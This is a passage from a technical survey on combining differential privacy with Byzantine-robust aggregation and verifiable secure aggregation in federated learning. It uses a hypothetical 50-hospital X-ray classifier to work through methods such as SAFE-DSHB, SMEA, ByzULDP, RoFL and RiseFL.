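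Local DP has a more basic weakness, because a corrupted client can leave out its own clipping and noise. Naseri and colleagues found that when only the honest clients used local DP, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which corrupted clients add false noise that hides each malicious update but cancels out when the server combines the updates. On average, the backdoor succeeded 90.3% of the time against six leading defences. The hospitals therefore cannot count on local privacy noise to protect them from members that break the protocol.

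### The same noise against privacy attacks

Naseri and colleagues also tested membership inference with four clients. The attacker was a client that sent manipulated updates to make other clients' records easier to detect. The table shows how often the attacker guessed correctly, with the classifier's accuracy in brackets. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Dataset | No defence | Local DP, ε = 8.6 | Central DP, ε = 5.8 |
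|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75% (82%) | 55% (68%) | 52% (69%) |
| Shopping records | 68% (84%) | 54% (65%) | 55% (70%) |
| Hospital discharge records | 66% (56%) | 58% (48%) | 52% (45%) |

Clipping alone reduced the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 75% to 74%, so clipping can stop a backdoor without protecting privacy. Local DP also worked against a curious server that isolated one client and manipulated the model that client received, reducing the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 91% to 53%. Both forms of DP protected privacy much better than their formulas guarantee at such high values of ε. But these are average accuracies, so a few patients could still be easy to identify.

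Neither local nor central DP gave useful protection against property inference. Clients trained a network to recognise gender in photographs of faces, while the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in another client's photographs. Local DP at ε = 10.7 had no significant effect, because it hides single records and many records shared the property. Central DP should help in theory because it hides a client's whole contribution, but with ten clients and ε = 4.7 the gender classifier was right only 57% of the time. At ε = 8.1 its accuracy rose to 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%. These results support the hospitals' decision to leave facts about a whole hospital outside their threat model.

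### Certificates against corrupted clients

User-level DP offers a way to certify a federated model against whole clients instead of single records. A trusted server clips every update, so even an attacker that multiplies its update by 50 can shift the sum only by the clipping bound. For a model with user-level (ε, δ)-DP, Xie and colleagues prove that k corrupted clients cannot change a prediction if

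k < (1/2ε) · ln[(p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the average confidence in the leading label and in the runner-up. The formula allows for any number of labels, so it is stricter than the two-label rule. With δ = 0, ε = 0.5 and confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, it certifies two changes instead of three.

The clearest result comes from telling the digits 0 and 1 apart with 200 clients. At ε = 0.63, the models had a clean accuracy of 97%, and the certificate covered up to four corrupted clients, or 2% of the total. It could not cover more because, with δ = 0.0029, the formula gives a limit of 4.5 clients even at complete confidence. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two digits, the limit falls to 1.7, so the certificate covers only one corrupted client.

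A smaller ε limits each client's influence more tightly, but the extra noise makes the models less confident, so more privacy does not always strengthen the certificate for predictions. The best ε was 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for judging the sentiment of tweets. The certificates also covered fewer corrupted clients when the honest clients' data differed more, as they would between hospitals with different scanners and patients.

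This approach looks impractical when five of 50 hospitals are corrupted. If the hospitals chose δ by the rule Xie and colleagues used, they would need a user-level ε below about 0.34 even with completely confident models. With only 20 training rounds and a network of a million parameters, a Gaussian estimate puts the length of the noise in each round at about 17,000C, which would overwhelm the sum of the 50 clipped updates, whose length is at most 50C.

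Xie and colleagues extend their theorems to item-level DP, where k is the number of poisoned records. The extension assumes that corrupted clients alter only their data and run DP-SGD as prescribed, so it does not cover an attacker who leaves out the noise.

### When privacy and robustness imply each other

Privacy and robustness are more closely connected in statistical estimation, such as estimating a population's average from a sample. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites two 2022 results, one by Georgiev and Hopkins and the other by Hopkins and others, as showing that privacy and robustness benefit each other when the server is trusted.

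Privacy leads to robustness by the same reasoning as in the simplest certificate. Suppose a pure ε-DP estimator gives a badly wrong answer with probability β on clean data. With k poisoned records, this probability is at most e^(kε)β. If ε = 1 and β is one in a million, five poisoned records can raise the probability to at most 0.015%. With 14 records, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee. The estimator therefore needs a very low failure rate on clean data.

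Conversely, a standard construction turns a robust estimator into a private algorithm. A robust estimator's answer stays close to the truth unless someone changes many records. The algorithm scores each possible answer by the smallest number of records that would have to change for the estimator to give that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2). This satisfies ε-DP because adding or removing one person's record changes any score by at most one. Answers far from the truth have high scores because the estimator is robust, so each of them is unlikely.

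Neither step carries over easily to deep networks. A classifier that is wrong on several per cent of X-rays starts with such a high β that the guarantee becomes useless after a few poisoned records. In the other direction, computing a score would mean searching through altered versions of 500,000 records and retraining the network on each. A network with millions of parameters also has so many possible bad settings that together they could outweigh the good ones, even if each is unlikely. The theory shows that a trusted trainer need not always sacrifice one goal for the other, but it does not give a practical way to train the hospitals' classifier. Allouah and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict when the server is curious.

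## Combining noise with robust aggregation in federated learning

If the hospitals use local DP without secure aggregation, the server can still replace the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, but the noise makes corrupted updates harder to recognise.

### Four robust aggregation rules

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both treat each of the d parameters separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, which for the hospitals means the middle 40 of 50.

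Krum compares whole updates. For each one, it sums the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, then uses only the update with the lowest total. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. However far away an outlier is, it has no more influence on this point than a nearby update does.

Suppose four honest clients send the values 1, 2, 2.5 and 4 for a single parameter, and a corrupted client sends 100.

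| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the honest values | 2.38 |
| Plain average of all five | 21.9 |
| Median | 2.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.83 |
| Krum | 2 |
| Geometric median | 2.5 (the same as the median for a single parameter) |

All four rules only approximate the average of the honest values. The possible error grows as the honest values differ more from each other, because a corrupted value is then harder to distinguish from them. Privacy noise increases these differences, and therefore the possible error.

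### How honest noise hides corrupted updates

Suppose each hospital sends one gradient per round for T = 1,000 rounds, computed over all its records, and wants item-level DP with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

2C√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (mε)

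in each coordinate, where C is the maximum length of one record's gradient. For the hospitals this is only 0.03C, but over a million parameters it adds up to a vector about 30C long. The gradient underneath is at most C long.

The Min-Max attack places a corrupted update about 30C from the honest mean, roughly as far as a typical honest update. Five corrupted hospitals all pushing in the same direction would then move the plain average by 3C, or three times the longest possible gradient. The honest hospitals' noise moves the average by about 4C, but in a new random direction each round, so it largely cancels out over time while the attackers' push builds up.

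A robust rule can also make the noise more harmful, as Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) warn in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*. Krum is an extreme case because it returns a single hospital's update, so the result would contain the full 30C of noise instead of the 4C left after averaging.

### Why researchers first judged the combination impractical

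*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* by Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) was the first theoretical study of this problem. Its criterion is that the server's result in each round must point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. An aggregation rule meets this criterion if the spread of the honest updates, divided by the length of the true gradient, stays below a constant that depends on the rule, n and f.

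Privacy noise makes this ratio very large. If a hospital averages the gradients of b records and wants (ε, δ)-DP for that round alone, the formula in the paper gives noise with a standard deviation of 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(bε) per coordinate. With b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise vector for a model with a million parameters has a norm of about 194C, so the ratio is at least 194. Reducing the ratio to 1 would require batches of at least 19,400 records, almost twice as many as each hospital has.

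The length of the noise generally grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters, and shrinks as the batch size b increases. Guerraoui and colleagues concluded that either the batch size must grow in proportion to √d or the share of corrupted clients must shrink as √d grows. They also showed that the training error can grow linearly with d, even for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Since modern networks often have more than 100 million parameters, they considered combining the two protections impractical.

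They acknowledged that their condition was sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that failed it might still work. They used it because nobody had found a necessary condition.

In 2023 Allouah and colleagues, four of whom had co-written the earlier paper, showed that its conclusion was too pessimistic. They cited Karimireddy and others, who had found the criterion unnecessarily restrictive. It is applied to each round separately, but training can succeed if the errors cancel out over many rounds. The ratio also counts the total spread over all coordinates, whereas a group of attackers has to push in a particular direction to do lasting harm. The 2023 method uses both facts.

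### SAFE-DSHB step by step

The method is called SAFE-DSHB, short for Safe Distributed Stochastic Heavy Ball. Each round runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters θ to all hospitals.
2. Each honest hospital draws b records at random, computes a gradient for each record and clips it to length C.
3. The hospital averages the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. Call the result g.
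4. It updates its momentum v, a running average of its noisy gradients, by v ← βv + (1 − β)g, and sends v to the server.
5. The server combines the 50 momentum vectors with a robust rule and moves θ a step against the result.

A corrupted hospital may send anything in place of v. The momentum uses only gradients that already contain noise, so sending it reveals nothing more about the patients. The privacy guarantee is item-level and protects each patient from the server and the other hospitals.

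Momentum makes corrupted updates harder to hide. With β = 0.99, v averages over roughly the last 100 rounds, which reduces the noise to about 7% of its original size, or from 30C to about 2C per update in the earlier example. The attackers must stay within a similar distance of the honest mean to avoid standing out, so five of them can move a plain average by only about 0.2C instead of 3C. The true gradient usually changes slowly, so averaging preserves most of it. If it changes quickly, the momentum lags, so β depends on the step size in the proof.

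SAFE-DSHB needs a message for every gradient step, so the hospitals would have to communicate far more often than in federated averaging with 1,000 local steps per round. They would also lose the protection that long local training gives against gradient inversion, and would rely on the noise instead.

### SMEA and a cheaper substitute

For the robust rule in step 5, Allouah and colleagues introduced SMEA (Smallest Maximum Eigenvalue Averaging). The server considers every group of n − f updates. For each group, it computes the largest eigenvalue of the updates' covariance matrix, which is their variance in the direction where they vary most. It then averages the group with the smallest such eigenvalue. In the example with five values, SMEA discards 100 and returns 2.38, the average of the honest values.

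Measuring variance in the worst direction helps because honest noise spreads over many directions. When updates carry 30C of noise, before momentum, the noise vectors of 45 honest hospitals are nearly at right angles to one another, so their total variance of about 900C² amounts to only about 20C² in any one direction. If five corrupted hospitals all sit 30C from the honest mean in the same direction, any group of 45 that includes all five has a variance of about 90C² in that direction. SMEA would therefore choose the 45 honest hospitals. To be included, the attackers would have to come within about 14C of the honest mean, even though honest updates are themselves about 30C from it.

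The drawback is the amount of computation. With n = 50 and f = 5, there are 2,118,760 groups, and finding the largest eigenvalue of a d × d matrix for each group takes on the order of d³ operations. For a model with a million parameters, this takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations per round, which is infeasible.

The hospitals could avoid most of this work because there are only 50 updates. The server can compute a 50 × 50 table of the updates' inner products once per round and obtain the same eigenvalues from it. Each group then needs only a small calculation, and all the groups together might take minutes. This shortcut does not help with larger federations, because 100 clients with ten corrupted ones form about 17 trillion groups.

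*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes CAF, a substitute that needs less computation and gives every update a weight instead of searching through groups. All weights start at 1. In each pass, the server computes the weighted average, finds the direction of greatest variance and measures how far each update lies from the average in that direction. It then reduces the weights of distant updates and sets the weight of the most distant one to zero.

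The passes continue until the total weight falls below n − 2f, which is 40 for the hospitals. Each pass eliminates at least one update, so there are at most 11 passes. The server then uses the weighted average from the pass with the smallest maximum variance. Like SMEA, CAF requires only the maximum number of corrupted clients, not an estimate of how much the honest updates vary.

### The price of privacy, robustness and both together

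For strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the final training loss of SAFE-DSHB with SMEA can exceed the lowest possible loss. After many rounds, the bound is a constant times the sum of three terms. The table shows these terms, without constants, for the hospitals with ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and d = 1,000,000.

| Source of error | Term | Value for the hospitals |
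|---|---|---|
| Privacy | d · ln(1/δ) / (ε²nm²) | 0.0023 |
| Interaction of privacy and robustness | (f/n) · ln(1/δ) / (ε²m²) | 0.00000001 |
| Differing data under attack | (f/n) · G² | 0.1 G² |

The privacy term shrinks as more hospitals join, because their noise partly cancels out. It shrinks even faster as each hospital's number of records grows, because each patient then has less influence on the average gradient and less noise is enough to hide it. Halving ε quadruples the term.

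In the last term, G² measures how far the honest hospitals' gradients typically lie from their average. The term remains even without privacy noise, because the server cannot always distinguish a hospital with unusual patients from a corrupted one. It exceeds the privacy term once G is greater than about 0.15C, so differences in the hospitals' scanners and patients may reduce accuracy more than the noise does.

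These values are useful only for comparing the terms. The missing constants are large and depend on C and the shape of the loss, so 0.0023 is not a prediction of the actual error.

The interaction term in the table also understates the error added by combining the two defences. The proof uses a robustness coefficient κ, defined so that the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates in the direction in which they vary most. For SMEA with five corrupted hospitals out of 50, κ is 0.56. The proof also yields a second interaction term, proportional to κd/(n − f), which the final formula absorbs into the privacy term because it grows no faster with d. With the constants in the theorem, this second term is about 80 times as large as the privacy error without attackers. Such constants are often far larger than necessary, but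 combining the defences certainly adds more than 0.00000001 to the error.

Replacing SMEA with a coordinate-wise or geometric median multiplies the interaction term in the upper bound by d, because the noise is then measured by its total variance, which grows with the number of parameters. The interaction term rises from 0.00000001 to about 0.0115, five times the privacy term. In general, the median's interaction term is f times the privacy term, so the noise adds more to the bound with each additional corrupted client the hospitals want to tolerate.

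Allouah and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same three terms, up to logarithmic factors, so no other method could do much better. The argument for the interaction term relies on the server not knowing which clients are corrupted. The server's result must therefore be reasonably accurate for every possible group of n − f honest clients, including groups in which one client's data differ from most of the others'. This requires the server to learn something about that client's data, but differential privacy limits how accurately it can.

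This lower bound does not apply to the hospitals' settings because, for 50 hospitals with 10,000 records each, it requires ε below about 0.008 and δ below about 0.00000025. According to the paper, a different proof technique could remove these conditions but would give a looser bound. The theorem therefore does not rule out a better method at ε = 1.

The bounds are also weaker for deep networks, whose losses are not strongly convex. For such networks, the paper proves only that the gradient becomes small, up to similar errors. A small gradient means training has nearly stopped making progress, which can happen at a poor solution.

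The experiments were much smaller than the hospitals' task. Allouah and colleagues trained a 69-parameter model to recognise phishing websites, using seven clients, three of them corrupted. The corrupted clients tried four attacks, including label flipping, "A Little Is Enough" and sending the honest average with its sign reversed. With SMEA, accuracy was around 80% at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75% at ε = 0.19, all with δ = 0.0001. These are good results with 43% of the clients corrupted, but such a small model hardly tests the main difficulty identified in 2021, which was the number of parameters.

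### When more noise improves generalisation

The three-term bound concerns the loss on the training records. The hospitals also care about the generalisation error, which is the loss on new patients minus the loss on the training records. Noise can reduce this error because it prevents a model from depending heavily on individual records.

Boudou and colleagues found that this benefit can reverse when some clients are corrupted. In their analysis of SAFE-DSHB without momentum, the generalisation error first rises and then falls as more noise is added. They explain this pattern with a two-stage attack.

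1. The corrupted clients behave inconspicuously for several rounds and observe the honest clients' noisy gradients. They then use membership inference to guess whether a certain record is in the training data.
2. They send harmful updates designed to pass SMEA, but only if they conclude that the record is present.

The attack makes the final model depend strongly on one record, which can make it generalise poorly. When privacy is weak, the attackers can usually tell whether the record is present. Extra noise then helps them, because it makes honest updates vary more, so SMEA lets through larger malicious ones. When privacy is strong, their guess is little better than chance, so they can't link the harmful updates to the record.

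For the weak-privacy range, Boudou and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how much one record can change the model's loss, and both grow in proportion to the noise. For the strong-privacy range, they use a general property of differential privacy, that changing one record can alter the expected loss by at most e^ε − 1 + δ times the maximum loss. This limit is about 11% of the maximum at ε = 0.1 but 172% at ε = 1, where it gives the hospitals no assurance.

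The attackers in this analysis can see every honest client's messages to the server. The hospitals' connections are encrypted, so a corrupted hospital would see only the shared model. The weak-privacy result is therefore a worst case that may overstate the danger to the hospitals.

The experiments used seven clients with 200 records each and usually one attacker. In each round, the attacker searched for the most damaging update that would still pass SMEA, instead of carrying out the two-stage attack. The noise levels were equivalent to values of ε from about 27 down to 0.1 at δ = 0.00001. For simple linear classifiers on artificial data and MNIST, the generalisation error rose and then fell as the noise increased, as predicted. Results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 followed a similar pattern but were harder to interpret. With weak privacy, models with more parameters generalised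 worse, though the error did not grow with the square root of d as the theory suggests.

A smaller generalisation error does not necessarily mean a better classifier. A model trained with overwhelming noise could do equally badly on the patients it was trained on and on new ones, so its generalisation error would be close to zero. Boudou and colleagues also note that privacy settings used in practice usually fall in the weak range, where more noise worsens both training and generalisation.

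### Hiding a whole client

SAFE-DSHB hides individual patients, but hiding everything a hospital contributes requires user-level DP. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, assuming a trusted server that adds the noise after aggregation. They argue that servers in healthcare and finance are legally accountable intermediaries, whereas Allouah and colleagues (2023) cited both fields as examples where trusting the server may not be viable.

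The server must add enough noise to hide the largest change that one honest client could cause in the aggregated result, and the size of that change depends on the robust rule. Suppose 24 hospitals send 0 for some parameter and 25 send 1. If the server uses the 25th value in order as the median, the fiftieth hospital alone decides whether the result is 0 or 1. Adding more hospitals would not reduce this maximum change. The trimmed mean averages the middle 40 values, so one hospital can move it by only about 1/40 of the change in its own value.

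Xiang and colleagues therefore use the trimmed mean in their method, ByzULDP. Each client clips its gradient, updates its momentum and sends the result. Before aggregating, the server mixes every client's vector with its own previous noisy result R:

β · R + (1 − β) · (the client's momentum).

Mixing R into each client's vector brings the vectors closer together, since R is the same for all clients. With β = 0.9, one client can influence the new result only a tenth as much as before, so the server can add a tenth of the noise. R already contains noise, so reusing it doesn't weaken privacy. Without the mixing, the error bound for deep networks would grow without limit as training continued.

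For strongly convex losses, the privacy part of the remaining error is proportional to

d · ln(1/δ) · (1 + f/n) / (ε²n²).

Xiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. The method's upper bound matches it up to constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. For deep networks, a gap remains between the two bounds.

The formula has n² in the denominator, so the number of clients must grow with √d to keep the error constant. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a million parameters, the formula gives about 5,000 for the 50 hospitals, compared with 0.0023 for item-level DP. Reducing it to 1 would require about 3,600 hospitals. Collecting more X-rays at each hospital would not help in the worst case, because all of a hospital's records could be identical. Unlike the 2023 lower bound, this one covers values of ε up to 1 for a group of 50.

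The experiments used 1,000 clients, 250 of them corrupted, to train convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 800 rounds. Each client held only two of the ten classes, and the attackers used four methods. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean consistently did best under attack. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from a reference point, was the only other rule to reach a useful accuracy within ByzULDP. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians failed because they needed too much noise.

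The comparison also included CAFCOR, the 2025 method for which Allouah and colleagues developed CAF. It offers user-level DP without a trusted server. Every pair of clients shares a secret random seed, which both use to generate the same noise. One client adds this noise and the other subtracts it, so it would cancel in a plain sum. Each client also adds less independent noise, which does not cancel. If corrupted clients give their seeds to the server, the server can remove the noise they share with honest clients, but not the noise that honest clients share with one another.

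CAFCOR was less accurate than ByzULDP with the trimmed mean but, unlike ByzULDP, it also protects clients from the server. The hospitals could instead hide their updates with cryptography and add less local noise, but then the server could not apply these robust rules directly.

### Removing the assumption of bounded gradients

The proofs for SAFE-DSHB and ByzULDP assume that gradient norms never exceed the clipping threshold C, so clipping has no effect. This assumption fails even for a quadratic loss, whose gradient grows with distance from the minimum. In practice, clipping does shorten gradients, which can systematically distort the direction of training.

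Islamov and colleagues remove the assumption with Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. Each client keeps a running estimate of its gradient and sends only a clipped, noisy version of the difference between its current momentum and that estimate. The server keeps a matching estimate for each client and applies a robust aggregation rule to these estimates. If a client's gradient stays at length 5 and the clipping limit is 1, ordinary clipping shortens the gradient to 1 in every round. If the client instead adds each clipped difference in full to an estimate that starts at zero, the estimate reaches length 5 after five rounds. With privacy noise, the method adds only a small fraction of each difference to keep the noise from building up, so the estimate takes longer to reach the gradient.

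The proof still assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the parameters and that the randomness from drawing batches is well behaved. Its bound holds with high probability for a single training run, whereas the bounds for SAFE-DSHB and ByzULDP hold on average over many runs.

The guarantee needs weaker assumptions, but its errors are too large for it to be useful to the hospitals. The privacy error is proportional to √d/(ε√(n − f)), which is about 150 at ε = 1, and the interaction error is proportional to √(f/n) · √d/ε, which is about 320. Neither depends on the number of records per hospital, because the method clips a client's whole update and adds enough noise to hide it. The interaction error is so large partly because the proof covers any rule whose accuracy depends on the total variance of the honest updates, including the median, and so does not benefit from SMEA's focus on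 the direction in which those updates vary most.

In the main experiments, 20 honest clients and a varying number of attackers trained two kinds of network on MNIST. The attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −10. With ε between 3 and 23, the new method matched or beat SAFE-DSHB and a simpler method without momentum. Under label flipping, all three became less accurate as the number of attackers grew, but the new method was usually the most accurate.

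These tests put SAFE-DSHB at a disadvantage because Islamov and colleagues clipped its batch gradient as a whole instead of each record's gradient, and did not count the privacy gained from drawing random batches. They restored both features in a further test with label flipping and stronger privacy, using a modified version of their own method for which they have no convergence proof. At ε = 0.1, SAFE-DSHB and the simpler method did slightly better than the modified method. With ten attackers among the 25 clients and ε between 0.3 and 3, the modified method did clearly better on the simpler of the two networks. On CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference between the three methods.

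## Checking client updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation would hide the hospitals' updates from a curious server, but the server could not then run robust aggregation rules such as the median, the trimmed mean and SMEA, because they compare individual updates. Cryptography can restore part of the lost robustness. Each hospital proves that its hidden update passes an agreed test, and the server checks the proof without seeing the update.

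### How masks hide an update

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 4, 7 and 1 and do arithmetic modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask: 30 for clients 1 and 2, 55 for clients 1 and 3, and 12 for clients 2 and 3. One client in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it, following the three-client pattern in Deshmukh's *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024).

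| Client | Number | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +30 + 55 | 89 |
| 2 | 7 | −30 + 12 | 89 (−11 modulo 100) |
| 3 | 1 | −55 − 12 | 34 (−66 modulo 100) |

The server adds 89, 89 and 34 to get 212, which is 12 modulo 100. This is the sum of 4, 7 and 1, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Clients 1 and 2 both send 89 although they hold different values. Since the masks are random, the server would be just as likely to receive 89 from client 1 whatever value that client held.

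In the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and others introduced in 2017, each client masks all d entries of its update and uses a modulus large enough that the true sum never wraps around. The protocol also works when clients disconnect. If client 3 drops out before sending anything, the server's total is 78, which still contains the masks 55 and 12. Each client has given the others shares of its keys in advance, so the remaining clients can help the server recover these masks. Subtracting them leaves 78 − 67 = 11, the sum of 4 and 7.

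Suppose client 3 is corrupted and enters 51 instead of 1. The server receives 84 instead of 34, and both values look equally random. The total rises to 62, but the server cannot tell which client caused this or remove its contribution. Model replacement, in which an attacker multiplies its update to dominate the average, therefore works as well under secure aggregation as without it.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

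A commitment lets a client fix a number without revealing it and prevents the client from changing it later. To commit to w, the client picks a secret random number r and publishes gʷhʳ, where g and h are public elements of a group in which anyone can compute powers but nobody can feasibly recover the exponent from the result.

Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them. If the three clients use their total masks (85, −18 and −67) as the random numbers, the server can compute

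(g⁴h⁸⁵) · (g⁷h⁻¹⁸) · (g¹h⁻⁶⁷) = g¹².

The powers of h cancel, and the server can find the exponent 12 by searching because the sum is small.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden number is true and reveals nothing else. A client can prove that its number lies between 0 and 15 by committing to four binary digits, then proving that each is 0 or 1 and that together they form the number. This works for 7, which is 0111, but not for 51, which needs six digits. In many such proofs, the client first commits to a random number μ, then receives an unpredictable challenge γ and answers with μ + γx, where x is the secret. The random μ hides x, and a client that lied about x could give a consistent answer only by guessing γ in advance.

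### RoFL: proving that an update is small

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combines masks with such proofs. Each client commits to every entry of its update and proves that either the largest entry or the length of the whole update stays within a bound.

Length is harder to prove because squares can wrap around. Modulo 100, the update (10, 3) has a squared length of 109, which becomes 9, so it would pass as an update of length 3. Clients must therefore also prove that each entry is small.

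The server discards an update whose proof fails. But if a client uses the wrong masks, the server detects only that the masks do not cancel in the total, and it restarts the round with other clients. Restarting would not help the hospitals, because all 50 take part in every round, including the one that used the wrong masks. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adds a proof that each pair's masks match, which identifies the inconsistent client.

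The 2026 method also avoids commitments whose security depends on exponents being hard to find, which is an advantage for medical data. RoFL publishes gʳ with each commitment, so an attacker who stored the messages could use a future quantum computer to find r and then the update.

### What a bound on length prevents

Lycklama and colleagues tested how well limits on the length of client updates protect two image classifiers from backdoors. One was trained to recognise handwritten digits with 3,383 clients, 30 of which took part in each round. The other was trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 clients, 40 per round. The attackers tried to make the classifiers mislabel either common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, or rare ones, such as sevens with a crossbar and aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours.

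Without a bound on update size, one client could plant a backdoor for common inputs in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 (digits) or 100 (photographs). Bounds of 4.0 and 5.0 stopped these attacks, even when the attacker knew the bound and optimised its update to fit within it. An attacker that took part in every round had more success, but only with rare inputs.

| Target | One malicious update, no bound | One malicious update, with a bound | One malicious client in every round, with a bound |
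|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | Worked, but faded within a few rounds | Failed | Below 10% success throughout |
| Rare inputs | Worked, and lasted at least 200 rounds on digits | Failed | 50% success after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs |

Backdoors for rare inputs survive because honest clients seldom have similar examples that would correct the model. Adding a trigger to common inputs has the same effect. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern, the backdoor's success rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on photographs. The attacker can follow the protocol while training on falsely labelled data, and the update will pass every check on its length.

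They consider such a persistent attacker unlikely among hundreds of thousands of phones, but a corrupted hospital takes part in every round. A bound would not stop it from slowly training the model to miss a rare form of the disease or ignore any X-ray with a white square.

The backdoor's success also depends on how many hospitals are corrupted. On digits, the backdoor for common inputs almost always failed when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the clients in each round, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. Five of 50 hospitals are 10%, which lies between the tested values. A bound on update length also doesn't stop the Min-Max attack, whose updates are about as long as honest ones. The bound only guarantees that five corrupted hospitals contribute no more than a tenth of its value to the average in any round.

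The bound on update length has to be tight enough to block attacks without slowing training. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a fixed bound constrains attackers less over time. Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the bound in each round to 1.5 times the median length that clients report. This bound stopped the attacks on common inputs without slowing training. Clients have to reveal the length of their updates but not prove it, because a minority of false reports cannot move the median far.

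### What the proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 entries, a client with a fast machine took 157 seconds to prove the update's length and sent 75 MB, which is 72 times the size of the plain update. The server took about 20 seconds to check each client. The times and the amount of data sent grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If the hospitals trained ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, each would spend nearly two hours per round on proofs. Checking all 50 hospitals would take the server about 12 hours per round, unless it spread the work over several machines.

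Checking a random sample of each update's entries is much faster than checking them all. The server picks the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, so they cannot tailor the updates to it. If at least 0.5% of the entries in a malicious update exceed the bound, a sample of about 3,700 entries has a one in 100 million chance of missing all of the violations, however large the model is. In a test with 48 clients and a network of 273,000 parameters, sampling shortened a round from an estimated 2,216 seconds to 131. Secure aggregation without proofs took 21 seconds. Accuracy was 85% with proofs and 86% without.

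Sampling works only for a limit on the largest entry. If the limit is on length, one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around and hide an update of any size. To enforce a limit on length, Lycklama and colleagues instead compressed the update before the proof, which reduced the time to 208 seconds and the accuracy to 82%.

### Other ways to check hidden updates

If the server can detect a bad update but not remove it, it has to abandon the round, and one corrupted client can stop training by sending a bad update every time. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires a protocol to add up all the valid updates and nothing else.

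In EIFFeL, the clients check one another using secret sharing. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. A client hides the number 10 as the value at x = 0 of the line 10 − 7x, and gives three clients the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, −4 and −11. Any two of them can reconstruct the line, but one value alone reveals nothing about the hidden number. With five corrupted hospitals, EIFFeL would require six shares to reconstruct an update. The other hospitals hold more than six shares, so the server can correct the false ones.

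EIFFeL can run any test that consists of additions and multiplications with public parameters. It generates heavy network traffic because each client sends every other client a share of every bit of its update.

Zhu and colleagues' system, RiseFL, checks the length of a client's update by random sampling. After the client commits to its update u, the client and server derive k random vectors from a shared seed. For a vector a of independent standard normal values, the squared inner product ⟨a, u⟩² equals the squared length of u on average. The client proves that the sum of these squares over the k vectors is small enough. With k = 1,000, it needs range proofs for about 1,000 numbers instead of 100,000 or more. Neither side can choose the vectors, so a malicious client cannot fit its update to them, and the server cannot pick (1, 0, …, 0) to learn about the first parameter.

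The test is slightly lenient because honest clients must almost never fail it. At k = 1,000, an update 1.2 times the length bound will very probably pass, while one 1.4 times the bound will almost certainly fail. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this leniency raises the maximum expected damage from an attacker by 24%.

ACORN, developed mainly at Google, uses exact proofs but sends far less data. A variant called ACORN-robust can remove bad updates, although Zhu and colleagues list ACORN as unable to do so. *Armadillo* (2025) improves on ACORN-robust by keeping constant the number of message rounds, which in ACORN-robust grows with the logarithm of the number of clients.

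ELSA (2023) divides the work between two servers run by separate organisations. As long as the servers do not collude, neither can read a client's update, but together they can check its length without the proofs that need the most computation. Lycklama and colleagues heard from companies that such arrangements are hard to set up, even when a non-profit runs the second server.

*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also needs two servers. It adapts a rule called FLTrust, in which a server computes a reference update from a small trusted dataset. Each client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The clients calculate their own weights, rescale their updates to the reference's length, encrypt the results and prove that they did all this correctly. One server adds up the encrypted updates, and the other decrypts only the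 total.

The table compares the systems. Zhu and colleagues measured the resource use of the first four with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, on one processor thread.

| System | Servers | Trust required | Tests | Removes bad updates | Client time and traffic | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
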